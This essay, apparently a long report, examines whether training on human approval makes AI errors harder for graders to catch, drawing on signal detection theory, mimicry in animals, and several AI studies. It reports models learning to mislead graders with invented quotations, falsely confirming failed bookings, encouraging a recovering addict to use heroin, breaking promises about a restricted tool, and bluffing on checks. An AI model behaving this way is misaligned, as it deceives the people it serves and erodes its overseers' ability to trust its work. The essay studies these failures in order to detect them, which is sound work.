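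When an AI system improves, accepted errors therefore fall by a smaller proportion than total errors. If the share of wrong work falls from 50% to 10% and the separation stays at 2, the system makes a fifth as many errors. But in a batch of 1,000, the number of errors that a rational grader accepts falls only from 79 to 54, because the grader has become more lenient. People who use the accepted work still benefit, since the share of it that is wrong falls from 16% to 6%.

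The false acceptance rate meanwhile rises from 16% to 54%, although the errors look no more convincing than before. A rising rate can therefore mean that errors have become more convincing, or that graders have become more lenient. If gold labels are available for a sample, one can distinguish these by calculating the separation:

*d*′ = *z*(share of right work accepted) − *z*(share of wrong work accepted)

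Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 15.9% becomes −1. The starting case gives 2.1 − 0.1 = 2 and the case with common errors gives 1 − (−1) = 2, so the grader can tell right work from wrong equally well in both.

### When errors come to look better

Suppose instead that training leaves the share of wrong work at 10% but halves the separation from 2 to 1. About 95% of errors now pass. Most of the increase comes from the errors looking better. If the grader still accepted the same share of right work as before, 86% of errors would pass. The rest comes from the grader relaxing the standard, which makes sense because appearance is now a weaker guide and nine items in ten are right. If right and wrong work looked exactly alike, the grader would accept everything.

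That depends, however, on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting an error is ten times as harmful as rejecting right work, a grader with a separation of 1 accepts 27% of errors and rejects 35% of right work. If errors and right work looked exactly alike, this grader would reject everything. As separation shrinks, graders move towards accepting all the work if *qc* is less than (1 − *q*)*b*, and towards rejecting it all if *qc* is greater. Training that makes errors more convincing could therefore lead graders in one workplace to accept many more errors, and graders in another to reject much more right work.

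### How costly rejections protect crude errors

A predator that leaves an insect alone is like a grader who accepts a piece of work. Attacking a wasp therefore corresponds to rejecting right work, with the sting as *b*, and passing over a hoverfly that mimics a wasp corresponds to accepting an error, with the lost meal as *c*. By the formula, a more painful sting should protect cruder mimics.

Pike and Burman tested this in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* (2023) with 30 staff and students at the University of Lincoln. The participants judged small patterns of blue and yellow pixels on a screen. Each pixel had a 50% chance of being blue in the originals, while in the mimics the chance ranged from 20% to 80%. After studying labelled examples, each person saw 30 patterns one at a time and chose whether to attack or skip each one. Attacking a mimic earned a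 point. Attacking an original lost a point and also triggered either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration from a wristband, depending on the person's randomly assigned group.

People facing the shock skipped cruder mimics than people facing the vibration did. They passed over mimics that were about 5.6 percentage points further from an even mix of colours, and they took longer to attack patterns that resembled the originals.

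In theory, a more cautious threshold should protect originals too, but the shock made no clear difference to how often people skipped them, possibly because they skipped 93% of originals overall, which left little room for improvement. Evidence from animals is also mixed. Pike and Burman describe an experiment in which great tits ate artificial prey made bitter to two degrees. The more bitter originals survived better, but the effect on mimics was too small to be statistically clear. A study of salamanders found no link between how poisonous the originals were and how closely the mimics resembled them.

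In *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013) reviewed eleven explanations for crude mimics and found the most support for the one that Pike and Burman tested, though researchers had examined only a few groups of species thoroughly. Their examples include the many harmless snakes of the American tropics that only roughly resemble deadly coral snakes. A predator that mistakes a coral snake for a harmless one may die. But some mimics that look crude to people may look perfect to their predators, and others may lack the genetic variation to improve.

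Graders rarely risk a shock, but rejecting work may still mean writing a justification, arguing with a colleague or missing a deadline, while accepting it takes one click. In the table, the share of errors that pass rises from 54% to 89% when rejecting work is made ten times as burdensome as accepting it. The additional errors are cruder ones that the grader would otherwise have rejected.

The grader may also not be the person a mistake harms. Suppose an accepted error harms a company ten times as much as a rejected correct item, but the grader is equally unhappy about both. If a rejected correct item counts as a loss of 1, the company loses about 555 per 1,000 items at the grader's threshold, compared with about 301 at the threshold that is best for the company. The flaw in the "/safedir" program is a plausible example, because a reviewer who sends the program back suffers the delay, while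 a break-in would harm whoever owns the private files.

The harm done by an error also varies from item to item. Using the example of someone deciding whether to cycle to work when the rain may be light or heavy, Lynn and colleagues show that the best threshold for the average harm differs from the average of the best thresholds for light and heavy rain. Suppose half of a grader's wrongful acceptances do as much harm as a wrongful rejection and half do 19 times as much. The average is 10 times as much, so a grader who cannot tell which items are dangerous should use the threshold of 1.05 from the table. Averaging the two separate thresholds gives only 0.64, which is too lenient. A grader who can tell the items apart does better with a threshold of −0.10 for the less dangerous ones and 1.37 for the more dangerous ones.

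Strict graders accept fewer errors at first, but if their decisions serve as the reward in training, they may also give the system more to gain from making errors look correct. Sherratt (2002), in *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, used a signal detection model to show that beyond a certain likeness, mimics gain little from further improvement if the original is harmful to attack or the mimic is rare. Errors also gain little from looking better when the grader is lenient. Under the lenient threshold of −1.25, making the average error look half a standard deviation better raises its chance of passing from 89% to 96%. Under the strict threshold of 1.05, the same improvement raises it from 15% to 29%.

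### When originals outnumber mimics

*Adelpha iphiclus* and *Adelpha serpa* are two tropical butterflies that look almost identical. The caterpillars of *iphiclus* eat plants that probably make the butterflies distasteful, while those of *serpa* eat mostly harmless plants, so biologists presume that *serpa* is the mimic. *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry* (Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues, 2018) compared a forest in Costa Rica, where the two are about equally common, with one in Ecuador, where *iphiclus* is much more common.

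At each site, the researchers put out 500 paper copies of each species, spread over 100 places, and left them for four days. The copies had plasticine bodies, which kept the marks of birds' beaks. In Costa Rica, birds attacked 30 originals, 56 mimics and 52 of an edible comparison species, so the mimic had no visible protection there. In Ecuador, birds attacked 10 originals, 9 mimics and 17 of the edible species. Both sites had equal numbers of paper originals and mimics, so if the ratio of originals to mimics explains the difference between the sites, the birds must have learned it from live butterflies.

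This agrees with the formula. A bird does better to look closely or take a chance when half of the lookalikes are mimics, but to leave them alone when nearly all are originals. Biologists call this pattern, in which a trait does worse as it becomes more common, negative frequency dependence. Errors that become common should likewise make graders more suspicious, although graders and errors may then keep changing in response to each other.

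The evidence from Ecuador is thin, however. If birds there had the same preference for the mimic as birds in Costa Rica, a split as even as 10 to 9, or one that favoured the mimic even more, would occur by chance about one time in twelve. Finkbeiner and colleagues argue that the small numbers do not explain the result, because the original received a similar share of all attacks at both sites (16% and 18%). But that comparison provides little information about the mimic. With only two sites, other differences between them, such as the local bird species or the supply of other food, could also explain the result.

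### How closely people follow the rule

The formula describes the best possible grader, and real graders depart from it. According to *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024), people in experiments often move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. They come closer to the best threshold when the kinds of item differ in frequency than when correct answers differ in reward. Animals sometimes move their threshold too far when rewards differ.

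In the starting case, a grader who moved the threshold only half as far from the midpoint as the formula recommends would accept 33% of errors instead of 54%, but would also reject 6% of right work instead of 2%. Adjusting too little for the harm errors do is more dangerous. Suppose accepting an error is ten times as bad as rejecting right work, and the grader adjusts fully for how rare errors are but makes only half the adjustment for how bad they are. The grader then accepts 32% of errors, instead of the 15% that would be best. People who check for rare but harmful errors may therefore need a rule for setting the threshold as well as a warning about the stakes.

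The formula also assumes that the grader already knows what errors look like. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* examined what happens when a predator doesn't know what mimics look like. The researchers filmed ants, ant mimics, and other small creatures walking, and had a statistical program classify their paths. The program correctly identified 74% of the mimics' paths as belonging to edible prey when its training data included all three groups, and 56% when the data left out the mimics.

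They also simulated predators that learn as they hunt and get no feedback about prey they leave alone. When mimics made up a third of all prey, the predators learned to recognise more than 70% of them, but when mimics made up 5%, they recognised only 58%. So rare errors may be more likely to get past graders, both because a rational grader is more lenient towards them and because an inexperienced one has had fewer chances to learn what they look like. The simulation left out hunger and forgetting, so its percentages are only illustrative. Still, showing graders known convincing errors, alongside correct work and obvious failures, would be a sensible way to give them the experience they lack.

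### Which features the grader uses

So far *x* has been a single number, but a grader has to work it out from several features, and pays more attention to some than to others. The young chickens that Taylor and colleagues tested, for example, responded most to colour and then to size. The researchers made 31 mimics by varying the plastic insects' colour, size, pattern and shape separately. They first trained 30 newly hatched chicks to expect a mealworm with the fly and nothing with the wasp. The trained chicks still pecked at every insect, so the researchers measured how long they hesitated. The median was 0.86 seconds for the fly and 1.28 seconds for the wasp.

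Size seems to have mattered even though the insects' lengths differed by at most 2 millimetres. The birds were inexperienced and in a laboratory, and hesitating is a milder response than refusing. A wild bird that had eaten many hoverflies might use other features.

Motivation seems to matter as well as eyesight. The great tits that learned to spot near-perfect copies lost only a little time if they opened a wasp's dish. Taylor and colleagues infer that wild birds may avoid crude mimics because checking isn't worth the risk, rather than because they can't see the difference. In a further experiment, all the new forms were mixtures or exaggerations of two wasp species. The birds became less selective as the trial went on, perhaps because the task was so hard that they stopped trying.

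People also give some features too much weight. In *An empirical test of 2-dimensional signal detection theory applied to Batesian mimicry*, Kikuchi, Malick and colleagues (2015) asked people to distinguish computer-generated mimics from originals by size, colour or both. People could use either feature when only one varied. When both varied, signal detection theory predicted their choices poorly, and they generally relied too much on colour. Their strategies also differed, so the average for a group of graders may describe none of them well.

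Poor weighting makes a grader accept more wrong work. Suppose a program's layout and its behaviour on unusual inputs vary independently, and that layout separates right from wrong work by 1 standard deviation and behaviour by 2. A grader who weights them in proportion to their usefulness gets a combined separation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. A grader who gives layout three times the weight of behaviour gets (3 × 1 + 1 × 2)/√(3² + 1²), or about 1.58. If 10% of the work is wrong, and accepting wrong work is as bad as rejecting right work, the grader with the best weights accepts 45% of the wrong work, the one who overrates layout accepts 73%, and one who looks only at layout accepts about 95%.

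Suppose training makes the layout of wrong programs as good as that of right ones but doesn't change how the wrong programs behave. A grader who switches to judging only behaviour still has a separation of 2 and accepts 54% of errors. A grader who keeps giving layout three times the weight of behaviour has a separation of only 0.63 and accepts over 99%. A grader who looks only at layout can no longer tell right programs from wrong ones and accepts everything. An error has to match right work only in the features the grader checks, and matching the features the grader overrates raises its chance of acceptance the most.

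A stricter threshold and a better check both reduce accepted errors, but a stricter threshold also rejects more right work. At a separation of 2, a grader who accepts only about 15% of errors rejects 17% of right work. If a new check raises the separation to 4, a grader who counts both mistakes equally accepts only 7% of errors and more than 99% of right work. For the "/safedir" program, such a check could be as simple as using it to try to open a file in "/safedir-private".

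## Testing whether approval training makes errors more convincing

The calculations so far show what would follow if approval training made errors look more like correct work, but only an experiment can show whether it does. In such an experiment, real people judge work that a system produced before and after the training, and the experimenter compares their verdicts with gold labels. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, but a later re-examination found serious faults in part of it.

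### Two tasks and 45 graders

In the question-answering task, the system chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Panels of three to five people with no time limit supplied the gold labels, the answers treated as correct. The other task was programming, with the two-test reward that imitated hurried graders.

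For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained the system separately with two reward models. One was task-specific and learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind. The other was general and learned from ChatbotArena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies and pick the better one. The language models were small, with about seven billion parameters each.

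The 35 graders for question answering were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes for each answer and could read the passage while judging it. Ten students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Graders did not know which version of the system had produced an output, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers had dropped applicants who did badly in a trial round, including some who blindly agreed with the system's arguments, so these graders were probably more careful than average.

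Training barely changed correctness, but it changed the verdicts a good deal.

| Setting | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

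The other two columns make it unlikely that the false acceptance rate rose because graders became more lenient. If correctness stays the same, the change in approval is the change in accepted wrong answers plus the change in accepted right answers, and the change in mistaken verdicts is the first minus the second. With the task-specific reward, approval rose by 6.0 points and mistaken verdicts by 15.6. Accepted wrong answers therefore rose by (6.0 + 15.6)/2 = 10.8 points, as a share of all answers, and accepted right answers fell by 4.8 points. The same calculation gives rises of about 8 and 1 points with the general reward, and of about 14 and 0 points in programming. More lenient graders would also have accepted more right answers, but nearly all the extra approval went to wrong ones.

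After the system was trained with the task-specific reward, graders did worse than random guessing, picking the wrong one of two answers more than half the time. Mistakes became more frequent for 71% of graders with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten programmers. The programmers put at least as much effort into checking the trained system's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds instead of 540) and writing slightly more tests. But there were only ten programmers, and a rise like theirs would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

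Wen and colleagues also trained versions with true correctness as the reward and had people repeat the grading on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than before. So the flaws in the reward seem to matter, not just the additional training.

### What the convincing errors looked like

Before training, the system's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to spot as wrong. One began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, each argument supported the same answer throughout. The system invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the later evidence could pass for research. When asked about moving money to open-access journals, the trained system supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations that named economists and gave exact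 sums. The grader agreed and cited the statistics as a reason.

Wrong programs from the initial version typically failed the first test a grader wrote, while those from the trained version could pass all three to five of the grader's tests. The training reward had not used the graders' tests, so the system had apparently learned to pass the sort of simple test that people write. The trained version's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Graders who could not follow the code relied on their tests instead, and were misled when wrong programs passed.

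Graders also look for familiar slips. One problem was to determine whether a cinema clerk could always give change to a queue of customers. The initial model's program looked at the two previous customers without checking that there were any, and graders spotted this easily. The trained model's program avoided that slip but was wrong in a less familiar way.

Some of the trained model's programs looked more correct than the initial model's but were less correct. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the initial model's passed 58.3%, yet the grader's tests found errors only in the initial model's program. In another case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% and the initial model's passed none, so the trained model's program may have looked more correct partly because it was. A false acceptance rate treats both cases alike because it counts a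 program as wrong if it fails any test.

### A re-examination of the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that the training left out most of the information needed to answer the questions. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

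The system saw only the opening of each passage, because the code cut the text off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues gave another AI model, GPT-4o, the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. In about 86–88% of cases, it was not. In those cases, the system could only guess and make the guess sound good. When they repeated the training, the system learned to give the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions.

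They next tried to repair the setup, using the general reward model. First they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell somewhat. Then they made three changes:

- They gave the full passage to both the system and the reward model.
- They replaced the language model, Llama 2, with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts.
- They had the system reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's instructions, which now distinguished quotations that matched the passage from those that did not.

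With these changes, accuracy rose to about 70%, and the reward rose along with it.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues kept the new language model and instructions but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the system needed the missing text to become more accurate. But accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose, so the new language model or the new instructions had already removed that part of the problem. The researchers did not test those two changes separately.

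Errors can become more convincing even if accuracy stays steady. Accuracy hardly changed in the original experiment either, and its main finding was that people accepted more of the wrong answers. Testing whether the repaired training had the same effect would require a new study with human graders, which Chandna and colleagues did not run. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model or repeat the programming experiment. Their budget was small, and each run on the long passages took eight powerful processors about three days.

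For programming, they only inspected the code and data. The training had cut off the end of roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They thought these faults could explain part of the result, but said they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of it.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They had kept the passage from the reward model to imitate weak supervision, because real graders cannot read a long passage for every answer. They said they had neither instructed the system to mislead anyone nor rewarded it for doing so. They added that training software commonly cuts long texts and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They granted that people could disagree about which deception counts as intended.

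The reply is persuasive about the developers' aims but less so about realism, because a grader with three minutes can look up a quotation or search the passage for a name, and that reward model could do neither. The paper also did not mention how little of the text the system itself was given.

The re-examination doesn't change the finding that people who had the passage or could run the program accepted more wrong work from the trained systems. It does change the explanation for the question-answering result. When a system can't find the right answer and its reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training has little to favour except persuasiveness. The same could happen on problems that are beyond a system's ability and that graders can't check, but the experiment doesn't show that it happens in ordinary training, and its 24-point rise is not an estimate of the usual effect.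 The programming result depends less on the missing text. Its main cause was probably a reward that consisted of two easy tests, and some developers may well use rewards that shallow.

### Fewer errors but a higher rate

The false acceptance rate can rise just because training has removed obvious errors, so even a perfectly run experiment can give misleading results. Suppose a system makes 100 errors. Sixty are obvious, and graders accept 10% of them. The other 40 are subtle, and graders accept 60% of them. Training then corrects 50 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else.

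| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 (6 accepted) | 40 (24 accepted) | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| After training | 10 (1 accepted) | 40 (24 accepted) | 25 of 50 | 50% |

The false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50% because of filtering, although fewer errors get past the graders in total. Resemblance would mean that the system's wrong answers to the same questions had come to look more like right ones.

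Wen and colleagues guarded against this by calculating the false acceptance rate only on questions that the system got wrong both before and after training. In the example, that leaves 50 errors, of which graders accept 25 before training and 25 after, so the measured rate correctly stays the same.

A matched comparison works best when the error stays the same. If a question has only two possible answers, a system that is wrong both before and after training has chosen the same wrong answer, so only the argument has changed. By contrast, two wrong programs for the same problem may have nothing in common. A matched comparison also leaves out new errors on questions the system used to get right. The questions it covers tend to be hard, so its result may not apply to errors on easier ones. In this experiment, each rate came from about 100 questions.

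Filtering can also happen within a single question. If a system used to make an obvious error on half of its attempts and a subtle one on the rest, and training eliminates the obvious error without making the right answer more likely, the matched rate rises even though neither error has changed. Weeding made barnyard grass look like rice in the same way. A matched comparison should still count this effect, because wrong answers to that question are now harder to spot.

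In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a real case in which filtering may have played a large part. They trained systems to answer questions about pictures, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. One system's accuracy rose from 61% to 77%. Ten people then judged 100 false sentences from each version's descriptions of the same images. The share they failed to catch (the false acceptance rate) rose from 30% for the initial version to 40% for the trained one, although the reward did not depend on human approval.

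The researchers had earlier asked volunteers to check false claims about pictures, then sorted the claims into obvious and elusive ones by how often and how quickly people caught them. Training reduced the system's error rate from 47% to 19% on questions about obvious claims, and from 67% to 43% on questions about elusive ones. Given the numbers of each in the dataset, elusive errors would rise from about 48% to 59% of all errors. If people catch 90% of obvious errors and 40% of elusive ones, that shift alone would lower detection by about 5 points, half of the observed fall. This estimate is rough because the ten people judged descriptions, not answers to those questions.

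Pang and colleagues also trained a version with larger penalties for errors on questions that people had found hard to judge. Its accuracy was 79%, slightly higher than with the plain reward, and people caught 77% of its false sentences. So training can also make the remaining errors easier to catch. The size of the improvement is uncertain, though, because the human test had ten participants and a single system.

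### When an unchecked answer pays better

Training on correctness can also favour wrong answers if it rewards answers that nobody has checked. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked small language models whether short programs were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker could confirm. Or it could answer "correct", which a few tests can never confirm. The reward was *r* for each failing input that the checker confirmed and *b* for every "correct", even when the program was buggy.

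If a proportion *p* of the model's proposed inputs really do make the program fail, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. Honesty should therefore survive when

*p* × *r* / *b* > 1

One of their models found a failing input in 73.5% of its attempts, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". In seven experimental conditions, covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended with the model nearly always bluffing. Some runs slightly below it also stayed honest, because practice raised the model's success rate before the bluffs took over. When Bottman and Oblomkov instead rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, improving did not increase the model's reward, and all runs below the threshold collapsed into bluffing.

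Rewarding honesty too much caused the opposite fault. At three times the break-even reward, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. These experiments had no human graders, so they do not measure how convincing an error is to people. But they give developers a condition to check before training, if the developers can estimate how often an honest attempt succeeds.

### Flattery is a different fault

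People can also approve of bad work because they like it. A chatbot that tells angry users they are right to be angry may get good ratings without misleading anyone about a fact. Researchers call this sycophancy. A rough way to tell it from a convincing error is to ask whether the person would still approve after learning the facts. Someone who praised a program would take the praise back after seeing it fail, while someone who enjoyed being flattered might not.

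In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found both faults in the same kind of training. They took a chatbot that had already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

In one setting, users wanted to book a table or a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. This false claim is convincing because the user cannot see the failed attempt. The user is in the same position as the grader in Lang and colleagues' theory, who reads only the log.

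In another setting, users described temptations and gave the chatbot good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. It told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small dose of heroin before an important evening was a great idea. This is mainly flattery, though it includes false claims. Even when only 2% of users responded well to such advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them from notes about their character and gave the others sensible answers. This training barely changed its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

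Williams and colleagues also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by suggesting that a film festival with subtitles might be tiring. The filter had removed the errors it could detect but missed a subtler one. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what such training can produce if people rate this way, but not how often they do.

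In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

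Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response and had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other things, so it could miss the same problems as the new reward. A test that uses the same signal as the training will tend to confirm that the training worked.

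The episode shows that a large company can miss a fault that its users rate highly. It is weaker evidence about convincing errors, because OpenAI described flattery and did not report how often users accepted false claims. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

### Systems that respond to what a grader rewards

None of the experiments described so far shows whether a system takes account of its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests this directly by training two copies of a language model on different sets of invented articles and other documents. One copy's documents said that graders reward finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's said the reverse.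 If the copies then behave differently, their behaviour depends on what they have learned about the grader.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said that graders reward honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Differences in coding style, such as which kind of loop the model used, also tended to grow across 14 further evaluations. The differences changed much less when the documents set users against developers and did not mention graders.

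This behaviour is above the lowest level on the scale from the stick insect to the bluffing poker player, because it changes with what the system believes about the receiver. A system like this would probably produce work that looks right if it believed that its graders judged by appearance. But Højmark and colleagues did not ask people to judge any work, so their results don't show that errors became more convincing. They also tested versions that the public never used, and safety training might have changed the behaviour.

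A system can also exploit its reward without any concept of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped. To an observer, this habit can look the same as a deliberate attempt to exploit the reward.

Attempts to detect errors from a language model's internal activity have given mixed results. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that worked well on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code on a secret cue, but it did little better than guessing on their own system's wrong programs. By contrast, Bottman and Oblomkov found that a simple detector could still read the right answer from a model that had come to bluff about logic puzzles. The results may differ because a detector can only find information the model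 represents, and a small model that writes a wrong program may not represent the fault at all.

### How good the graders are to begin with

Three human studies from 2026 are more informative about the people whose approval is used in training than about training itself, but they affect how to design a test. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about what a piece of code should do. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. The separation is therefore *z*(74%) − *z*(51%), or about 0.6, far below the value of 2 in the starting case of the earlier calculations. With so little separation, graders miss many errors even if training has not made those errors more convincing, so a test has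 to include a version of the model from before training.

A system's reputation can also change graders' verdicts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a record of helpful advice made AI advisers, but not human advisers, more persuasive. Graders may therefore accept more errors from the improved version simply because they know it is the improved version.

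In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between two texts and found that 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Many preferences seem too weak for people to recognise later. When Wu corrupted half of the preferences used to train a reward model, choosing the outputs it scored highest was no better than choosing at random, yet its scores kept rising. AI judges also missed more than half of the swaps when they could not see their earlier reasoning. A test of correctness should therefore ask for a verdict on each item and compare it with a gold label, rather than rely on which of two outputs people or AI judges prefer.

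### A test protocol

A developer or an outside evaluator could test for convincing errors as follows:

1. **Keep several versions.** Save the system from before approval training and from after it. If possible, also train a control version on gold labels, with everything else the same.
2. **Check that the right answer was within reach.** Look at the exact text that the system and the reward model received during training, and make sure that nothing essential was missing.
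3. **Choose new tasks.** Use tasks that resemble ordinary work and played no part in the training. Get gold labels from a check that the reward did not use.
4. **Mix right and wrong outputs.** Give graders the same proportion of each from every version, so that a change in how common errors are does not make them more lenient or more strict.
5. **Hide the source.** Assign outputs at random, don't reveal which version wrote them, and show each grader a question only once.
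6. **Copy the real conditions.** Use the kind of people who do the checking in practice, with their usual time and tools. Record their confidence, reasons and the tests they ran.
7. **Classify the errors.** Have other people, who also don't know the source, sort the errors by type and seriousness. This shows whether the mix has changed.
8. **Report more than one rate.** Give the correctness of each version on an ordinary sample of its work, the shares of right and wrong outputs that graders accepted, the separation, and the false acceptance rate on tasks that both versions got wrong. Also estimate how many accepted errors there would be per 100 ordinary requests.
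9. **Ask about liking separately.** Ask graders whether an output is correct and, as a second question, whether they like it. If liking rises and the verdicts on correctness don't, the training has probably made the system more pleasing and not more convincing.

The combination of results then points to a cause.

| Result after training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Graders accept more right work and more wrong work, and the separation is unchanged | Graders have become more lenient |
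| The false acceptance rate rises over all errors but not on matched tasks | Training has removed obvious errors |
| The false acceptance rate rises on matched tasks, and the separation falls | Errors have become more convincing |
| The same happens in the control version trained on gold labels | The cause is something other than the approval reward |

An evaluator needs about 90 wrong outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance from 30% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% requires about 350 from each. These figures apply only if verdicts are independent, but one careless grader can affect dozens of verdicts, so adding graders is better than giving each one more to judge.

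## What makes a signal hard to fake

If a test shows that training has made errors more convincing, graders need a hard-to-fake signal, meaning evidence that is much harder to produce for wrong work than for right work. Biologists and economists have studied a similar problem for decades. Animals and job applicants often gain by seeming better than they are, yet others still rely on many of their signals. Researchers disagree about whether a signal must burden the sender to be honest, and the answer affects what a grader should ask for.

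### Zahavi's handicap principle and Grafen's model

A peacock's long tail probably makes survival harder, and Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, proposed that peahens prefer long tails for that reason. On this account, the tail is a handicap, and a male who has survived with it has shown his quality. In this first version, all males with the trait carry the same burden and the weaker ones die. *The Handicap Principle*, a critical review by Penn and Számadó (2019), reports that mathematical models of this version failed. In 1977 Zahavi added that males adjust the size of the ornament to their condition, because a given ornament burdens a strong male less than a weak one. But he still held that signals are reliable because they are wasteful, since only an animal with plenty to spare can bear the waste.

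*Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) turned the argument into a mathematical game. Each male has a quality *q*, which females cannot see, and a level of advertising *a*, which they can. A female uses *a* to estimate the male's quality as *p*, and she does best when *p* equals *q*. The game is at equilibrium when no male would gain by advertising differently and no female would gain by interpreting the advertising differently.

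Grafen showed that an honest equilibrium exists if advertising lowers a male's fitness, seeming better raises it, and a little more advertising harms better males less, relative to what they gain from seeming a little better. Conversely, he proved that if males gain from seeming better, and better males advertise more at a stable equilibrium, then their signals must be honest, and advertising must lower fitness, especially for worse males. Advertising more must do some harm, or every male would do it, and it must harm better males less, or they would not be the ones who advertise most.

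In his worked example, a male's fitness is

*w* = *p*ʳ × *q*ᵃ

Here *q* is the male's chance of survival when he advertises at the minimum level, *a* = 1. Advertising more reduces that chance to *q*ᵃ. The number of mates is proportional to *p*ʳ, so *r* measures how choosy females are. The table applies his solution with *r* = 3 and a lowest quality of 0.2. The last row shows a male of middling quality who advertises as much as the best male.

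| True quality | Advertising | Chance of survival | Fitness (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 8.7% | 10.8 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 21% | 109 |
| 0.5, posing as 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.8% | 4.2 |

The impostor would attract about four times as many mates, but his chance of survival would fall to about a tenth of what it was, so he is better off being honest. Even honest advertising greatly reduces survival. A male of quality 0.5 would have a 50% chance of survival if he advertised as little as possible, and he loses most of that chance by advertising honestly. Grafen concluded that Zahavi was right and that honest signalling of this kind requires waste.

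### What a cheat would pay

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, objected that signals stay honest because of what a cheat would have to give up to send them, regardless of what honest signallers give up. Suppose that having AI work accepted is worth 10 units of effort to whoever submits it, and that the grader accepts only work that comes with a certain kind of evidence. Submitters provide the evidence if doing so takes them less than 10 units of effort.

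| Cost for right work | Cost for wrong work | Who provides it | What the grader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | Right work only | Which work is right |
| 5 | 5 | Everyone | Nothing |
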